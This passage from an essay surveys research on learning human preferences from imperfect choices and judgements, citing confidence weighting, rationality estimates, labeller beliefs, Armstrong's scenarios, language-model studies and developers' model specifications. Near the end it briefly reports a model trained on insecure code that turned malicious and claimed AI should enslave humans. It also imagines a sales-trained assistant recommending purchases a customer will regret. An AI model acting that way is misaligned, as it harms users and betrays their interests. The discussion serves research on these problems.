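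Judges can also score how likely each attempt is to be good, instead of ranking attempts. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) assume that the learner's examples mix an expert's moves with those of weaker players. A judge gives some of the moves a confidence score, the probability that the move came from the expert. The learner weights each move by its score divided by the average score. If the average is 0.5, a move with a score of 0.9 counts 1.8 times and one with a score of 0.1 counts 0.2 times. One version of the method trains a classifier on the scored moves to estimate scores for the rest. Wu and colleagues report that scoring a small portion of the examples significantly improves the result.

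They point out that judges need less skill than performers. For example, a basketball fan can recognise a bad pass even if she could not have made a better one. The learner could also score the woman's choice of crisps. After she says "I shouldn't have", there is a 27% chance that she wanted them. If she wants 90% of what she eats on average, the learner would divide 27% by 90% and count the crisps as 0.3 of an ordinary choice.

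This approach needs some examples of good behaviour, because if everyone makes the same mistake, no weighting will reveal the right choice. It also needs accurate scores, which are hard to collect, so later researchers tried to reduce the amount of scoring. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) adjusts the weights during training to improve a separate measure of how well the imitation works. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (2022) learns to predict scores in a related setting where they are easier to collect. Bu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, work out scores for individual steps without human scoring, and report that this raised a robot's success rate by 40.3% on average. They also found that penalising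 bad steps matched people's intentions better than discarding them.

These savings make sense when a robot arm is picking something up and everyone agrees on what counts as success. With preferences, somebody still has to say what counts as a good choice. Horter and colleagues' 2026 experiment applied weighting to chatbots, using a language model's estimate of bias in place of the human score.

### Using the gap between approval and action

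People often do one thing and approve of another. In a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Sammy Martin suggested treating actions and approval as two sources of evidence about preferences, each with different biases. He assumed that a person's preferences and beliefs are the same whether she is acting or approving. If so, any difference between what she does and what she approves of must come from bias.

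Suppose a woman spends three hours an evening on her phone, but approves an assistant's plan for one hour. Her preference plus the bias in her actions makes three hours, and her preference plus the bias in her approval makes one. Subtracting the second from the first removes the preference and leaves a two-hour difference between the biases. But this doesn't show what she wants. She may want one hour and lack self-control, or want three and be embarrassed to say so, or want two, with her actions biased an hour upwards and her approval an hour downwards.

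The learner therefore needs to know something about which channel to trust. Martin expects approval to be less biased, or at least differently biased, because people discount the future less in what they say than in what they do. That seems reasonable for phones, but it would lead the learner to trust the wrong channel for the man who avoids dating sites if shame distorts what he approves of. The method also cannot detect a bias that affects both channels equally. Martin acknowledges that developers would still need labels for what counts as a bias. He hopes they would need fewer, and considers how many fewer an empirical question.

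He suggested first checking whether systems trained on the two channels behave differently. Khambatta and colleagues have since done something similar, and their models of actual and ideal preferences picked different articles for about two people in five. But both models learned from what people said, so the comparison wasn't quite between approval and action. Ellis and Huang (2026) had choices and written instructions from the same people, but did not use the differences between the two to look for bias.

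### Measuring how reliable each kind of feedback is

A person may be good at comparing two routes for a robot but bad at steering it. Most systems still assume the same reliability, β, for everything she does. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead estimate separate values of β for demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to stop a robot.

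The researchers first ask a person to pretend to have certain preferences, such as liking red squares and disliking blue ones. They collect her feedback on that basis and find the β that best fits it. Then they use this β to interpret her feedback when they don't know what she wants. In simulations of noisy but unbiased people, the fitted values worked almost as well as the true ones. When the people were very noisy, the fitted values worked much better than setting β to 1.

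Overestimating someone's reliability did more harm than underestimating it, so Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when in doubt. Suppose a woman values fruit 2 more than cake but takes the cake by accident, and the learner is deciding between the truth and the reverse, that she values cake 2 more. Her mistake multiplies the odds against the truth by e^(2β), where β is the reliability the learner assumes. That factor is about 2.7 if β is 0.5 and about 400 if β is 3. If the learner assumes a β of 3 for her lunch choices and 0.5 for her answers to a similar question about the same two foods, one mistaken lunch choice will cancel out six correct answers.

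A person's reliability also affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting. A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because the person chooses among many possible actions, but a very noisy person will often choose an action that reveals little. A comparison offers only two options, but the learner can choose both to be informative. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback from reliable people, while comparisons were better than demonstrations when people were unreliable.

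Fitting β worked less well for biases. It helped with short-sighted people and with people who attended only to the most intense moments, but not with optimists who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A learner that knew the exact bias often did far better. In a study with seven real people and deliberately slippery controls, fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

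A remark such as "I shouldn't have" could also get its own β. Milli shows how to treat many kinds of signal as choices among options, including unstated ones. For example, switching a robot off is a choice not to leave it on. Saying "I shouldn't have" can likewise be treated as a choice not to stay silent.

Calibration is the difficult part, because experimenters can tell people which squares to like but not which snacks to be tempted by. Problems with known answers could measure how well people spot their own errors in probability, but not how well they recognise temptation. Even within one type of feedback, a single β may be too crude. Enke and colleagues found that the most confident people were more often right on some problems and more often wrong on others. Horter and colleagues got better results by estimating the reliability of each choice, which supports a finer-grained approach.

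### Predicting what people would think after reflection

People judge better when they have time to think, but their time is expensive. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and training a system to predict the slow ones. In the paper's example, a student can tell in 30 seconds whether a video lecture seems useful, but may need hours of checking to find that it is full of errors.

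They tested the idea on questions with factual answers. More than 800 people judged whether a politician's statement was true or whether one quantity was bigger than another (for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg). For the quantity questions, people gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it over the next minute, and then had three more minutes for a final answer. The algorithms had to predict final answers that the researchers had held back. The researchers also hid most of the other final answers during training to imitate a small budget.

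| Method | Error on quantities, all final answers available | Error on quantities, 97% of final answers hidden | Error on political statements, 97% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Regression on other people's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Predict the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The errors are average squared differences between the predicted and actual probabilities. The regression was somewhat less accurate with few slow judgements, but still did better than always predicting 50%. Predicting the true answer with certainty did worse than predicting 50%, because even after thinking, people were often unsure or wrong. A system that predicts reflective judgements accurately will therefore reproduce the mistakes in them. Using the true answers did help when the method allowed for people's doubts. Predicting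 the probability that people typically gave to true statements, or to false ones, gave an error of only about 0.11 on both kinds of question.

Evans and colleagues call their dataset problematic. Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They could not distinguish real differences between most participants from noise, and they had too few questions for an algorithm to learn which ones were difficult. The regression was one of the two best methods even though it ignored the wording of the question and who was answering. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a system could learn how a particular person's mind would change. The researchers also tried asking people how useful they found machine-learning papers for their own research, which is closer to a preference, but didn't get enough answers. Ought's project page, *Predicting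 Slow Judgments*, lists the data-collection app as discontinued.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) uses a similar division in a reward model. The model gives a quick verdict and reasons at length only if that verdict is uncertain. This saves computation on the model's own judgements and does not predict human ones. But developers could apply the same rule to people and pay for slow judgements only where the quick ones are uncertain. People in the 2018 study were less likely to change quick answers that they were confident about, which gives the rule some support. The rule would fail on problems where the wrong answer feels right, because people would give that answer quickly and confidently, and developers would not ask them to think again. Showing people the consequences of a choice, as in hindsight feedback, might expose some of those errors.

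### How programmers' assumptions get in

All these methods leave decisions to the people who build the system. Armstrong illustrates this with a company that wants to remove clickbait from its feeds. The programmers collect examples and train a network to recognise how users engage with them. The network finds more candidates, and the programmers label the clear cases and retrain it. After several rounds they inspect the network, remove features that look like errors, and audit the results from time to time.

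They might do the same to build a system that recognises dogs. But people can check whether something is a dog without knowing what anyone wants, whereas every clickbait label contains a judgement about the reader's preferences. The programmers also make such a judgement when they decide that the system works well enough for them to stop. When they think they are debugging the system, they may be replacing its assumptions about readers with their own.

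A programmer who finds celebrity gossip worthless may see that the filter lets it through, treat this as a fault and correct it. Some readers will be grateful, but others enjoyed the gossip and never thought that clicking on it was a mistake. She will not be able to tell from the data that her change made the filter worse for them.

Milli and colleagues' work on Twitter shows how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of correction. They revised their model because it implied that most engagement with a notification was a sign that users did not value it, which they thought implausible. The revision had a factual basis, since the data showed that users were more likely to reject notifications they had opened. But the researchers looked for a fault because the results conflicted with their expectations, and they were satisfied once the results matched. They might never have examined a faulty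 model whose results had matched from the start.

Armstrong thinks programmers can use their own judgement in most cases, because people's assumptions about one another are similar enough. He also thinks there may be no other easy way. He advises programmers to recognise when they are making assumptions and to look for cases where users would disagree. He expects a system to make bad errors in unfamiliar situations, because ideas like "what she really wants" don't have neat boundaries that a few examples could reveal. In practice, developers could record each correction they make because a result looked wrong, and show a sample of these corrections to the users they affect.

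### What a label leaves out

Suppose the woman with the crisps clicks a button marked "mistake". If the learner treats her judgement as correct, it can infer that some other option was better for her than eating the crisps. The click doesn't show which option that was, how much better it was, why she chose badly, or whether the same choice would be wrong on another night.

| What is missing | Possible meanings of "mistake" | A question that could help |
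|---|---|---|
| The alternative | She should have eaten fruit, or nothing | What should you have done instead? |
| The size of the error | She is mildly annoyed, or she has a medical reason to avoid salt | How much would you give to undo it? |
| The type of error | She was tempted, or she misread the packet | What went wrong? |
| How far it generalises | It was wrong tonight, on work nights or always | Would it have been a mistake on Saturday? |

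These details affect what an assistant should do. If she misread the packet, it should tell her what the packet says. If she was tempted, it could offer to stop buying crisps, but that would be excessive if she was only mildly annoyed. As with the shoppers who chose stockings by position, her explanation of what went wrong may deserve less trust than her judgement that something went wrong.

A learner can also generalise wrongly from correct labels. In Brown and colleagues' experiment with the video game Pong, the ranking of the attempts was accurate, but the learned reward function favoured long, close games. That fitted the attempts the learner had seen, and the ranking didn't show that the goal was to win. Similarly, a woman might label five late-night snacks as mistakes because she ate them while working, and the learner might conclude that she should never eat after ten.

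Even a comparison between two attempts can be ambiguous. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (last revised April 2026), uses a driving game that awards 50 points for reaching a goal and 1 point for each coin, and deducts 1 point per move. In one clip the car may collect more points, while in another it makes better decisions on the way to a goal it has not yet reached. Labellers will prefer the first clip if they judge by results so far and the second if they judge the decisions. A learner that assumes the wrong standard will misinterpret their answer.

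Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to use whichever standard the algorithm assumed. Showing them the relevant totals worked well, but developers can do this only if they already know the reward function. Training people in the standard also worked well, although in a follow-up with an unfamiliar task, participants failed to apply one of the standards, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. The researchers wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves, which is easy to verify in a game with fixed points but much harder with someone's views about her own life.

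### What labellers believe about the machine

A labeller's answer can also depend on what she thinks the machine can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or by a longer, safer one. A labeller who wants a quick and safe journey prefers the cliff road if she thinks the car will drive perfectly. If training then produces a car that sometimes swerves, her mistaken belief about its ability will have led her to train it to take a road it can't handle.

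To test whether such beliefs affect real judgements, the researchers showed one group of people a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of clips that showed a car driving legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well. If we picked one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other was. This is a small effect by the usual standards, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

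Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the consequences on a small grid with a goal that added 200 points and a cliff that deducted 200. A simulated labeller compared routes, assuming the agent would move at random a certain share of the time. The table shows the trained agent's average score.

| Share of random moves the labeller assumes | Agent makes no random moves | 10% random moves | 30% random moves | 50% random moves |
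|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best score in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which did best when the labeller expected it to be perfect. The researchers recommend telling labellers about a system's known limitations, or collecting labels in rounds and showing labellers how the current version behaves before each round.

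The same problem can affect judgements about people. If a woman's brother says she shouldn't have entered a marathon, he may think she doesn't really want to run it, or he may doubt that she can finish. Only the first is evidence about her preferences, so the learner should ask him what he expects to happen.

Labellers may also change their answers because they know a machine will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they thought it should have. Some kinds of teaching are fairly harmless. Milli proves that when a person may be choosing examples to teach a reward function, a learner is more robust if it assumes she is simply pursuing that function. But if a woman labels every late-night snack a mistake because she thinks an AI should promote healthy eating, a learner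 that takes her labels literally will get her own preferences wrong.

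## Whether a few labelled judgements are enough

The woman who labels every late-night snack a mistake, because she thinks an AI should promote healthy eating, is using her labels to get something. Anyone who gives a judgement could be doing the same, which leads to an objection to relying on judgements at all:

1. A rationality judgement is itself an act, such as saying a sentence or clicking a button.
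2. Many planner-reward pairs can explain any pattern of acts, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.
3. A learner that has only the judgement therefore can't tell whether the person meant it, said it to be polite or had some other purpose.
4. So the learner has to know how to interpret people before it can use their judgements to interpret them.

Collecting more judgements doesn't help. In his 2020 essay, Armstrong argues that the problem extends to everything people have said or written. One of the simplest explanations of all this is that everyone is perfectly rational and talks about their wants and mistakes only to achieve some aim, as a dishonest politician does in speeches. A learner that started from this theory could read every psychology textbook and learn only what psychologists tend to write.

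### Asking people which statements to trust

Developers could collect examples of lies and half-truths, label them, and train the learner to discount similar statements. Armstrong objects in *Normative assumptions* that this still relies on asking people, now about whether their statements are true. If we doubt someone who says "I am not racist", we have no better reason to believe her when she adds that she was telling the truth. If someone else labels her statements, the learner depends on his judgement, which is also biased. A third person could check his labels, but that person's judgements would need checking too.

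The regress stops when developers decide to treat some judgements as true. Armstrong did this in the example of the sword and the iPhone, where he had to assume that the woman's stated regret was true before he could tell from her words which gift she wanted.

The objection shows that judgements cannot establish their own reliability, but it does not show that they are useless. The number of judgements the developers have to vouch for depends on how far each one generalises. Suppose a person makes 1,000 kinds of choice, and for each kind she either wants what she picks or wants to avoid it. If the same answer holds for every kind, one trusted label settles all 1,000. If the answer for each kind is independent of the others, 20 trusted labels settle 20 kinds and leave 980 open.

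Armstrong suggests starting with labels that might generalise well. Developers would first train an AI to recognise the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves. The AI would then study people's judgements and ask questions, using those categories to interpret the answers. Nobody would have to label which judgements were true. Armstrong admits that a label such as "this is shame" is itself a human answer, as is everything else developers train an AI on, but he expects some answers to be more useful than others.

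He has not tested the proposal. A system that could recognise shame might notice it in what the man with the blocking software says about himself. That would help, but someone would still have to tell the system whether shame is a reason to trust the man less.

### Armstrong's two scenarios

Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labels are enough. Developers might tell an algorithm that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often fail to think of things they have never seen anyone do. The algorithm forms its own categories of preferences, beliefs and biases from these examples, and its categories turn out to be close to ours. The labels contain little information themselves, but they give the algorithm a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then learn what people want from a vast amount of other material, such as psychology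 papers, encyclopaedias and novels, and can start to recognise lies, metaphors and exaggerations.

In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few labelled judgements to be enough. The brain reuses its machinery. Moral objections to impurity, for example, draw on part of the emotion of disgust. Some biases may also resemble preferences more than other biases. For example, anchoring and a taste for chocolate both change what someone will pay, while hindsight bias and the illusion of control (overestimating one's influence over events) look quite different from anchoring and from each other. An algorithm that has learned that anchoring is a bias may therefore have learned very little about hindsight bias.

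An algorithm whose learned "preferences" were really a mixture of preferences and irrationality would get the labelled cases right but go wrong on others. Developers could correct it with more examples, but each correction would help only with similar cases.

Giving the algorithm more human writing to read might not help either. Armstrong takes a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before recording this as a human preference, a sensible reader would ask whether Herodotus really said it, what he had lived through, and how much warfare has changed since. Answering those questions requires an understanding of people, which the algorithm was supposed to get from reading. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty. Even an ideal learner with unlimited computing power will misclassify images if its labels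 are wrong or it has too few examples to settle the ambiguous cases.

Developers could try to have the algorithm look for theory of mind itself, the ability people use to make these judgements. Optimistically, a few examples and an encyclopaedia article would be enough for the algorithm to find this ability in a model of the brain and copy it. But the ability may be as hard to separate from the rest of the brain as preferences are, in which case the algorithm would already need a theory of mind to find it.

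One of Armstrong's readers thought that an AI would separate preferences from everything else because this makes prediction easier. If a description of two hockey teams keeps what each team wants separate from how it plays, only one part has to change when the teams switch ends. Armstrong replied that the separation may be simple only for those who already have a theory of mind, though he accepted that it might also be simple for a machine and thought this worth testing. The hockey example suggests that an AI would benefit from representing goals. But the AI could equally represent each team as trying to lose and always choosing the worst way to do it, and that description is just as easy to update when the teams switch ends.

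### An alien who trusts the wrong statements

Armstrong also imagines how a capable observer could go wrong from the start. An alien studying humans notices that they say different things in public than in private, and when emotional than when calm. Members of her own species are sincere when they speak publicly and with strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too and treats their calm private remarks as a social convention.

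She finds plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them, so their actions fit the praise. Some people even write calmly that strong emotions are authentic, and she concludes that they occasionally reveal the truth by accident.

A person who thinks calm remarks carry no weight will politely agree when someone calmly explains her mistake, then ignore the explanation. If people make the same point publicly and passionately, she hears others passionately contradict them. She also notices that their passion is forced, because they planned their speeches calmly beforehand. She then adds a true exception to her theory, that planned emotional speeches are no more sincere than calm ones, and this makes her harder to correct.

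Some readers suggested that the alien compare what people say with the facts. She could pick something people have a motive to lie about, such as who broke a window, and check whether their public or private statements were more accurate. One reply was that psychologists who design such tests already share their subjects' theory of mind. The test would probably still teach her something about honesty. But she has no similar way to check what people say they want, so she would have to assume that people who are truthful about facts in private are also truthful in private about their wants.

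Another reader suggested ignoring speech and watching how the aliens, or humans, spend scarce resources such as energy. But humans pass up many chances to make money that a cleverer observer would spot, and the observer might conclude that they don't want to be rich. The reader replied that ants like sugar even though a spill in the kitchen doesn't attract every ant for ten miles. A good model would include what the ants, or the humans, had noticed. The observer would still need assumptions to distinguish people who haven't noticed an opportunity from those who don't care about it and those who can't plan far enough ahead to take it.

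One commenter denied that the alien was wrong. Some people say things they don't mean when they are upset, but others use excitement to say what they would otherwise hold back. Armstrong himself calls the preference for calm private speech only a rough approximation. The disagreement shows that not everybody may share even a basic assumption about when to believe people.

The most practical objection was that developers must give an AI labelled examples anyway, and that these would show it which kind of speech to trust. The alien can explain away a correction because it reaches her as more speech, whereas developers can train a correction into an AI whether or not the AI would find it convincing. The AI therefore can't dismiss the labels, though it could still generalise from them wrongly.

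### What a complete model of the brain would leave open

Under Armstrong's essay on the two scenarios, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would solve the problem. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless it came with a way of reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. Armstrong's answer distinguishes three levels of knowledge:

| Level | What an observer knows about the cake eater | What remains open |
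|---|---|---|
| Black-box | What she would choose in any situation | How she arrives at her choices |
| White-box | Every step by which her brain produces a choice | Which parts are wants, beliefs or errors |
| Structured white-box | The steps, with each part correctly labelled | Nothing about how she chooses or what she wants |

Engineers often have to move from black-box to white-box knowledge, guessing how a device works from its inputs and outputs. Many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, but preferring simple ones works well. This approach fails at the next step, when the observer has to label the mechanism's parts.

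Suppose the observer has a complete but unlabelled wiring diagram of a brain and knows only that beliefs and preferences both feed into whatever selects actions. The observer could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without breaking this rule. It could also attach them to two wires that only pass signals along, and call the rest of the brain the action selector. This absurd labelling is simpler than a sensible one because the observer doesn't have to describe the boundaries between parts. It is also almost the same as the indifferent pair, in which the planner alone determines the actions and the person has no preferences.

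Further assumptions can rule out such labellings. Armstrong suggests that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany personal crises, and that shouting and a red face indicate anger. An observer with access to the brain would probably need fewer of these assumptions, because researchers could directly identify some parts as involved in pleasure or memory, for example. People already have some labelled knowledge of one another. For example, if someone freezes on a stage, we assume she is afraid.

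A reader found it hard to accept that a perfect simulation of his brain would not reveal his preferences. He knew what he wanted, so he thought the simulation must contain that information. After some discussion he concluded that an observer would still have to specify which part of the simulation "feels like" it has values. There may be no such part, because preferences could be something that onlookers infer from many processes at once. The observer would then need to know how onlookers make that inference.

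Researchers often take a "grey-box" approach, in which they choose a family of possible mechanisms in advance and use behaviour to select among them. For example, *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory. Its method assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, and its memory model is probably too simple for real people. The choice of a family of mechanisms is a normative assumption. If a woman misses a dental appointment because she dreads it, an observer whose model allows only for forgetting will conclude that she forgot.

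### What language models have learned from human writing

Large language models partly test the optimistic scenario. They learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people describe their wants and mistakes, and users can prompt them with a sentence or two to interpret someone's behaviour.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues gave language models the ranking tasks with sweets and electric shocks. They also asked the models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, each with two gambles. The table shows correlations for both kinds of task when the models reasoned step by step.

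| Model | Predictions and people's actual choices | Predictions and the higher average payoff | Preference rankings and people's rankings, sweets | Preference rankings and people's rankings, electric shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
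| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The strongest models interpreted choices much as people do, but they predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher average payoff. People often turn it down. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen. Models may overestimate human rationality because authors and editors remove mistakes from much of the writing that models learn from.

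A model that overestimates people's rationality will tend to treat their mistakes as preferences. People seem to have the same tendency, so the models may have learned it from them. But Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the same gambles, so they could not tell whether people would have done better than the models.

One proposal is to train separate models, one to match how people expect others to behave and one to match how people do behave. Learning preferences requires both abilities together. For example, a system has to expect a man at a roulette table to bet on black after a run of reds, and also recognise that he is mistaken about the odds.

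The models in that study are now old, and newer work complicates the idea that step-by-step reasoning makes models rational. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that cues about earlier items in a prompt shift models' choices on a neutral question. This sensitivity to context remains high in frontier models, and reasoning can increase it. These are the models' own choices, so the result doesn't show how well they interpret people. Still, if a model is used as a judge, its verdict on a purchase might also depend on what came earlier in the prompt.

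Researchers have trouble separating preferences from errors even in language models, where they can specify the preferences themselves. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models took on personas with set priorities and made choices. The choices reflected the personas' broad priorities more reliably than the exact balance between them. The researchers predicted further choices better when they estimated both the preferences and the decision errors from behaviour than when they assumed that the models pursued the intended priorities, whether perfectly or with some imprecision.

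This could mean that the models had adopted slightly different priorities from the ones in their instructions, that the tasks were poor at revealing priorities, or that the researchers' account of how models choose was wrong. Better predictions alone cannot show which explanation is correct, for the same reason that they could not show what the cake eater wants.

### Using a model's common sense to interpret choices

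*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) comes closer to using language models in the way the optimistic scenario requires. It begins with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that she chose Brown for its small classes rather than its earlier place in the alphabet. The standard method for learning from choices treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason. But a language model asked to explain the choice in words will usually give a sensible answer.

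Their method transfers that common sense to the learner in several steps:

1. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, such as pairs of films.
2. It condenses the reasons into a small number of dimensions, such as emotional depth, and compares options on each one.
3. The researchers find the direction that best matches each dimension in the numerical representation of the options, which has 4,096 numbers per option.
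4. When a person makes choices, the learner explains them using only these dimensions (ten for films) and ignores all other differences.

The user can also correct the learner. After each choice, she sees a few statements about what the learner would infer from it and can confirm, remove or change them. If she picked a sad film only because it was short, she can delete the inference that she loves emotional films.

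Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. The learner predicted people's later choices better when restricted to the ten dimensions than when restricted to random directions. People's corrections could improve the predictions further, and people preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes.

This is good evidence that a language model's judgements about what matters can replace assumptions that developers would otherwise write by hand. It is weaker evidence about mistakes because the researchers, like Ellis and Huang, scored predictions against people's later choices, which included mistaken ones. Confirming the reason for a choice also doesn't show whether the choice was a mistake. A woman who always picks undemanding films when she is tired, and always regrets it, could truthfully confirm that she picked tonight's film because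 it was undemanding.

Horter and colleagues' experiment remains the more direct test of whether a model can identify mistakes. Their second model detected some biases much better than others, which is roughly what the pessimistic scenario predicts, although a weak detector could also produce this result. The two scenarios predict different results for unfamiliar cases, so a better test would use biases that nobody has written about. Researchers could invent new situations, ask people which choices were mistakes, and check whether models' answers match people's as often as they do for well-known biases.

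Language models make the circularity objection less of a practical problem, at least for familiar cases. Developers no longer have to build a theory of mind from a handful of labels, because they can use a model to predict what people would say about a choice. The objection still holds logically. A model that perfectly predicts what people call a mistake provides black-box knowledge of their judgements, and developers still have to decide whether to treat those judgements as correct.

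### Understanding a judgement and acting on it

A system can know what people would call a mistake without that knowledge affecting what it does. A shopping assistant whose training rewarded sales might be able to explain why a customer will regret buying crisps at midnight and still recommend them. The alien could likewise learn to predict every human judgement about sincerity and go on ignoring calm speech.

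Training may also fail to draw on what a model knows. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite experiments in which a language model trained to write insecure code then behaved maliciously in situations unrelated to coding, even asserting that AI should enslave humans. A person who saw the same examples would be unlikely to draw that lesson. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that this happens because human ideas about what counts as a reasonable inference do not constrain how training adjusts a model's internal numbers, even though the model can express those ideas in words.

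Some developers now write down how they want their models to interpret people. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. Askell, its primary author, joined Irving in 2019 in arguing for learning what people would prefer after reflection.

The constitution applies a similar standard to people's reliance on Claude, which is acceptable if a person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude should simply provide it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her programming. The constitution also warns against technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment.

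Reflective endorsement is a normative assumption, because it favours explanations in which people's considered judgements express what they want and their lapses do not. To apply it, Claude usually has to predict what the user would endorse, because it can't wait for them to reflect. Anthropic limits such predictions by asking Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, ask when there is real ambiguity, and avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

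Anthropic is in effect relying on something like the optimistic scenario. The constitution gives a few examples for Claude to extend, and Anthropic expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. Anthropic also describes how this could fail. If it trained Claude to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, Claude might learn more broadly that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

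The standard would not settle what to do for the man with the blocking software, who might well endorse it on reflection. The constitution says that people often see fostering isolation as corrosive, which is a reason not to help him stay alone. It also says that they see paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, which is a reason not to argue with him. It leaves Claude to weigh these two reasons.

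OpenAI puts more emphasis on instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow both the wording and the intent of an instruction. A user who says "clean up my desktop", for example, doesn't want all the files deleted. To avoid paternalism, OpenAI makes as many defaults as possible easy to override, so a user's history or the context of a request can be enough to change them. The company updated the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list mostly clarifications, including some on how models should interact with teenagers.

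*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging moral questions very broadly. OpenAI does say that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. But someone has to decide what benefits a user who asks for help with something she will regret, and an instruction to respect her intent helps only if it is clear which of her intentions counts.

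Neither company claims that its models always behave as described. OpenAI tested several of its models against the Model Spec and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole document, so a model could score well while often misjudging what users want. They also measure agreement with OpenAI's standard, not with users' own judgements. Researchers would have to ask the same users again after they had reflected to find out whether a model gives help that people endorse on reflection.

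## Conflicting judgements and judgements an AI can influence

Someone who answers the same question twice may sincerely give two different answers. The woman with the crisps calls them a treat when asked at midnight and a mistake when asked at breakfast. A learner has to decide what to do with this conflict, which it may have helped create, because the answer it gets depends on when it asks.

### Adding up one person's judgements

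Armstrong proposed a way to handle such conflicts in a research agenda, which he discussed on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). The aim is to combine the judgements a person makes around the same time into a utility function, which gives every outcome a number.

The agenda starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, as in "I'd rather be rich than poor". He looks for these comparisons in the person's mental models instead of her behaviour, and he accepts that treating them as her preferences is a normative assumption. The system would find them by asking short hypothetical questions, because long questioning can create new preferences. It would then weight each answer by how strongly she feels, group similar answers, extend them to new situations and add them up.

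Meta-preferences can raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about, but they don't automatically override them. For example, a vague wish to be more conventional need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

Suppose the woman answers questions about the crisps once at night and once in the morning:

| | Night | Morning | Average | After lowering cravings by 2 | After also discounting unstable answers |
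|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the taste | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight on avoiding salt | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Balance in favour of eating | +5 | −3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |

On a plain average, she wants the crisps. She doesn't if she also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, that cravings should count for less. The last column uses a rule from *Full toy model for preference learning*, which applies the agenda to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The rule subtracts the standard deviation of the answers from each weight, so that opinions that change with mood or wording count for less. The standard deviation is 3 for her answers about taste and 1 for her answers about salt.

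The robot example also shows a weakness in the procedure. The robot makes no judgement about whether a blue egg is better on the conveyor belt or on the floor, so the procedure gives the two categories the same average value. As a result, it assigns a positive value to some positions on the belt that are bad by common sense.

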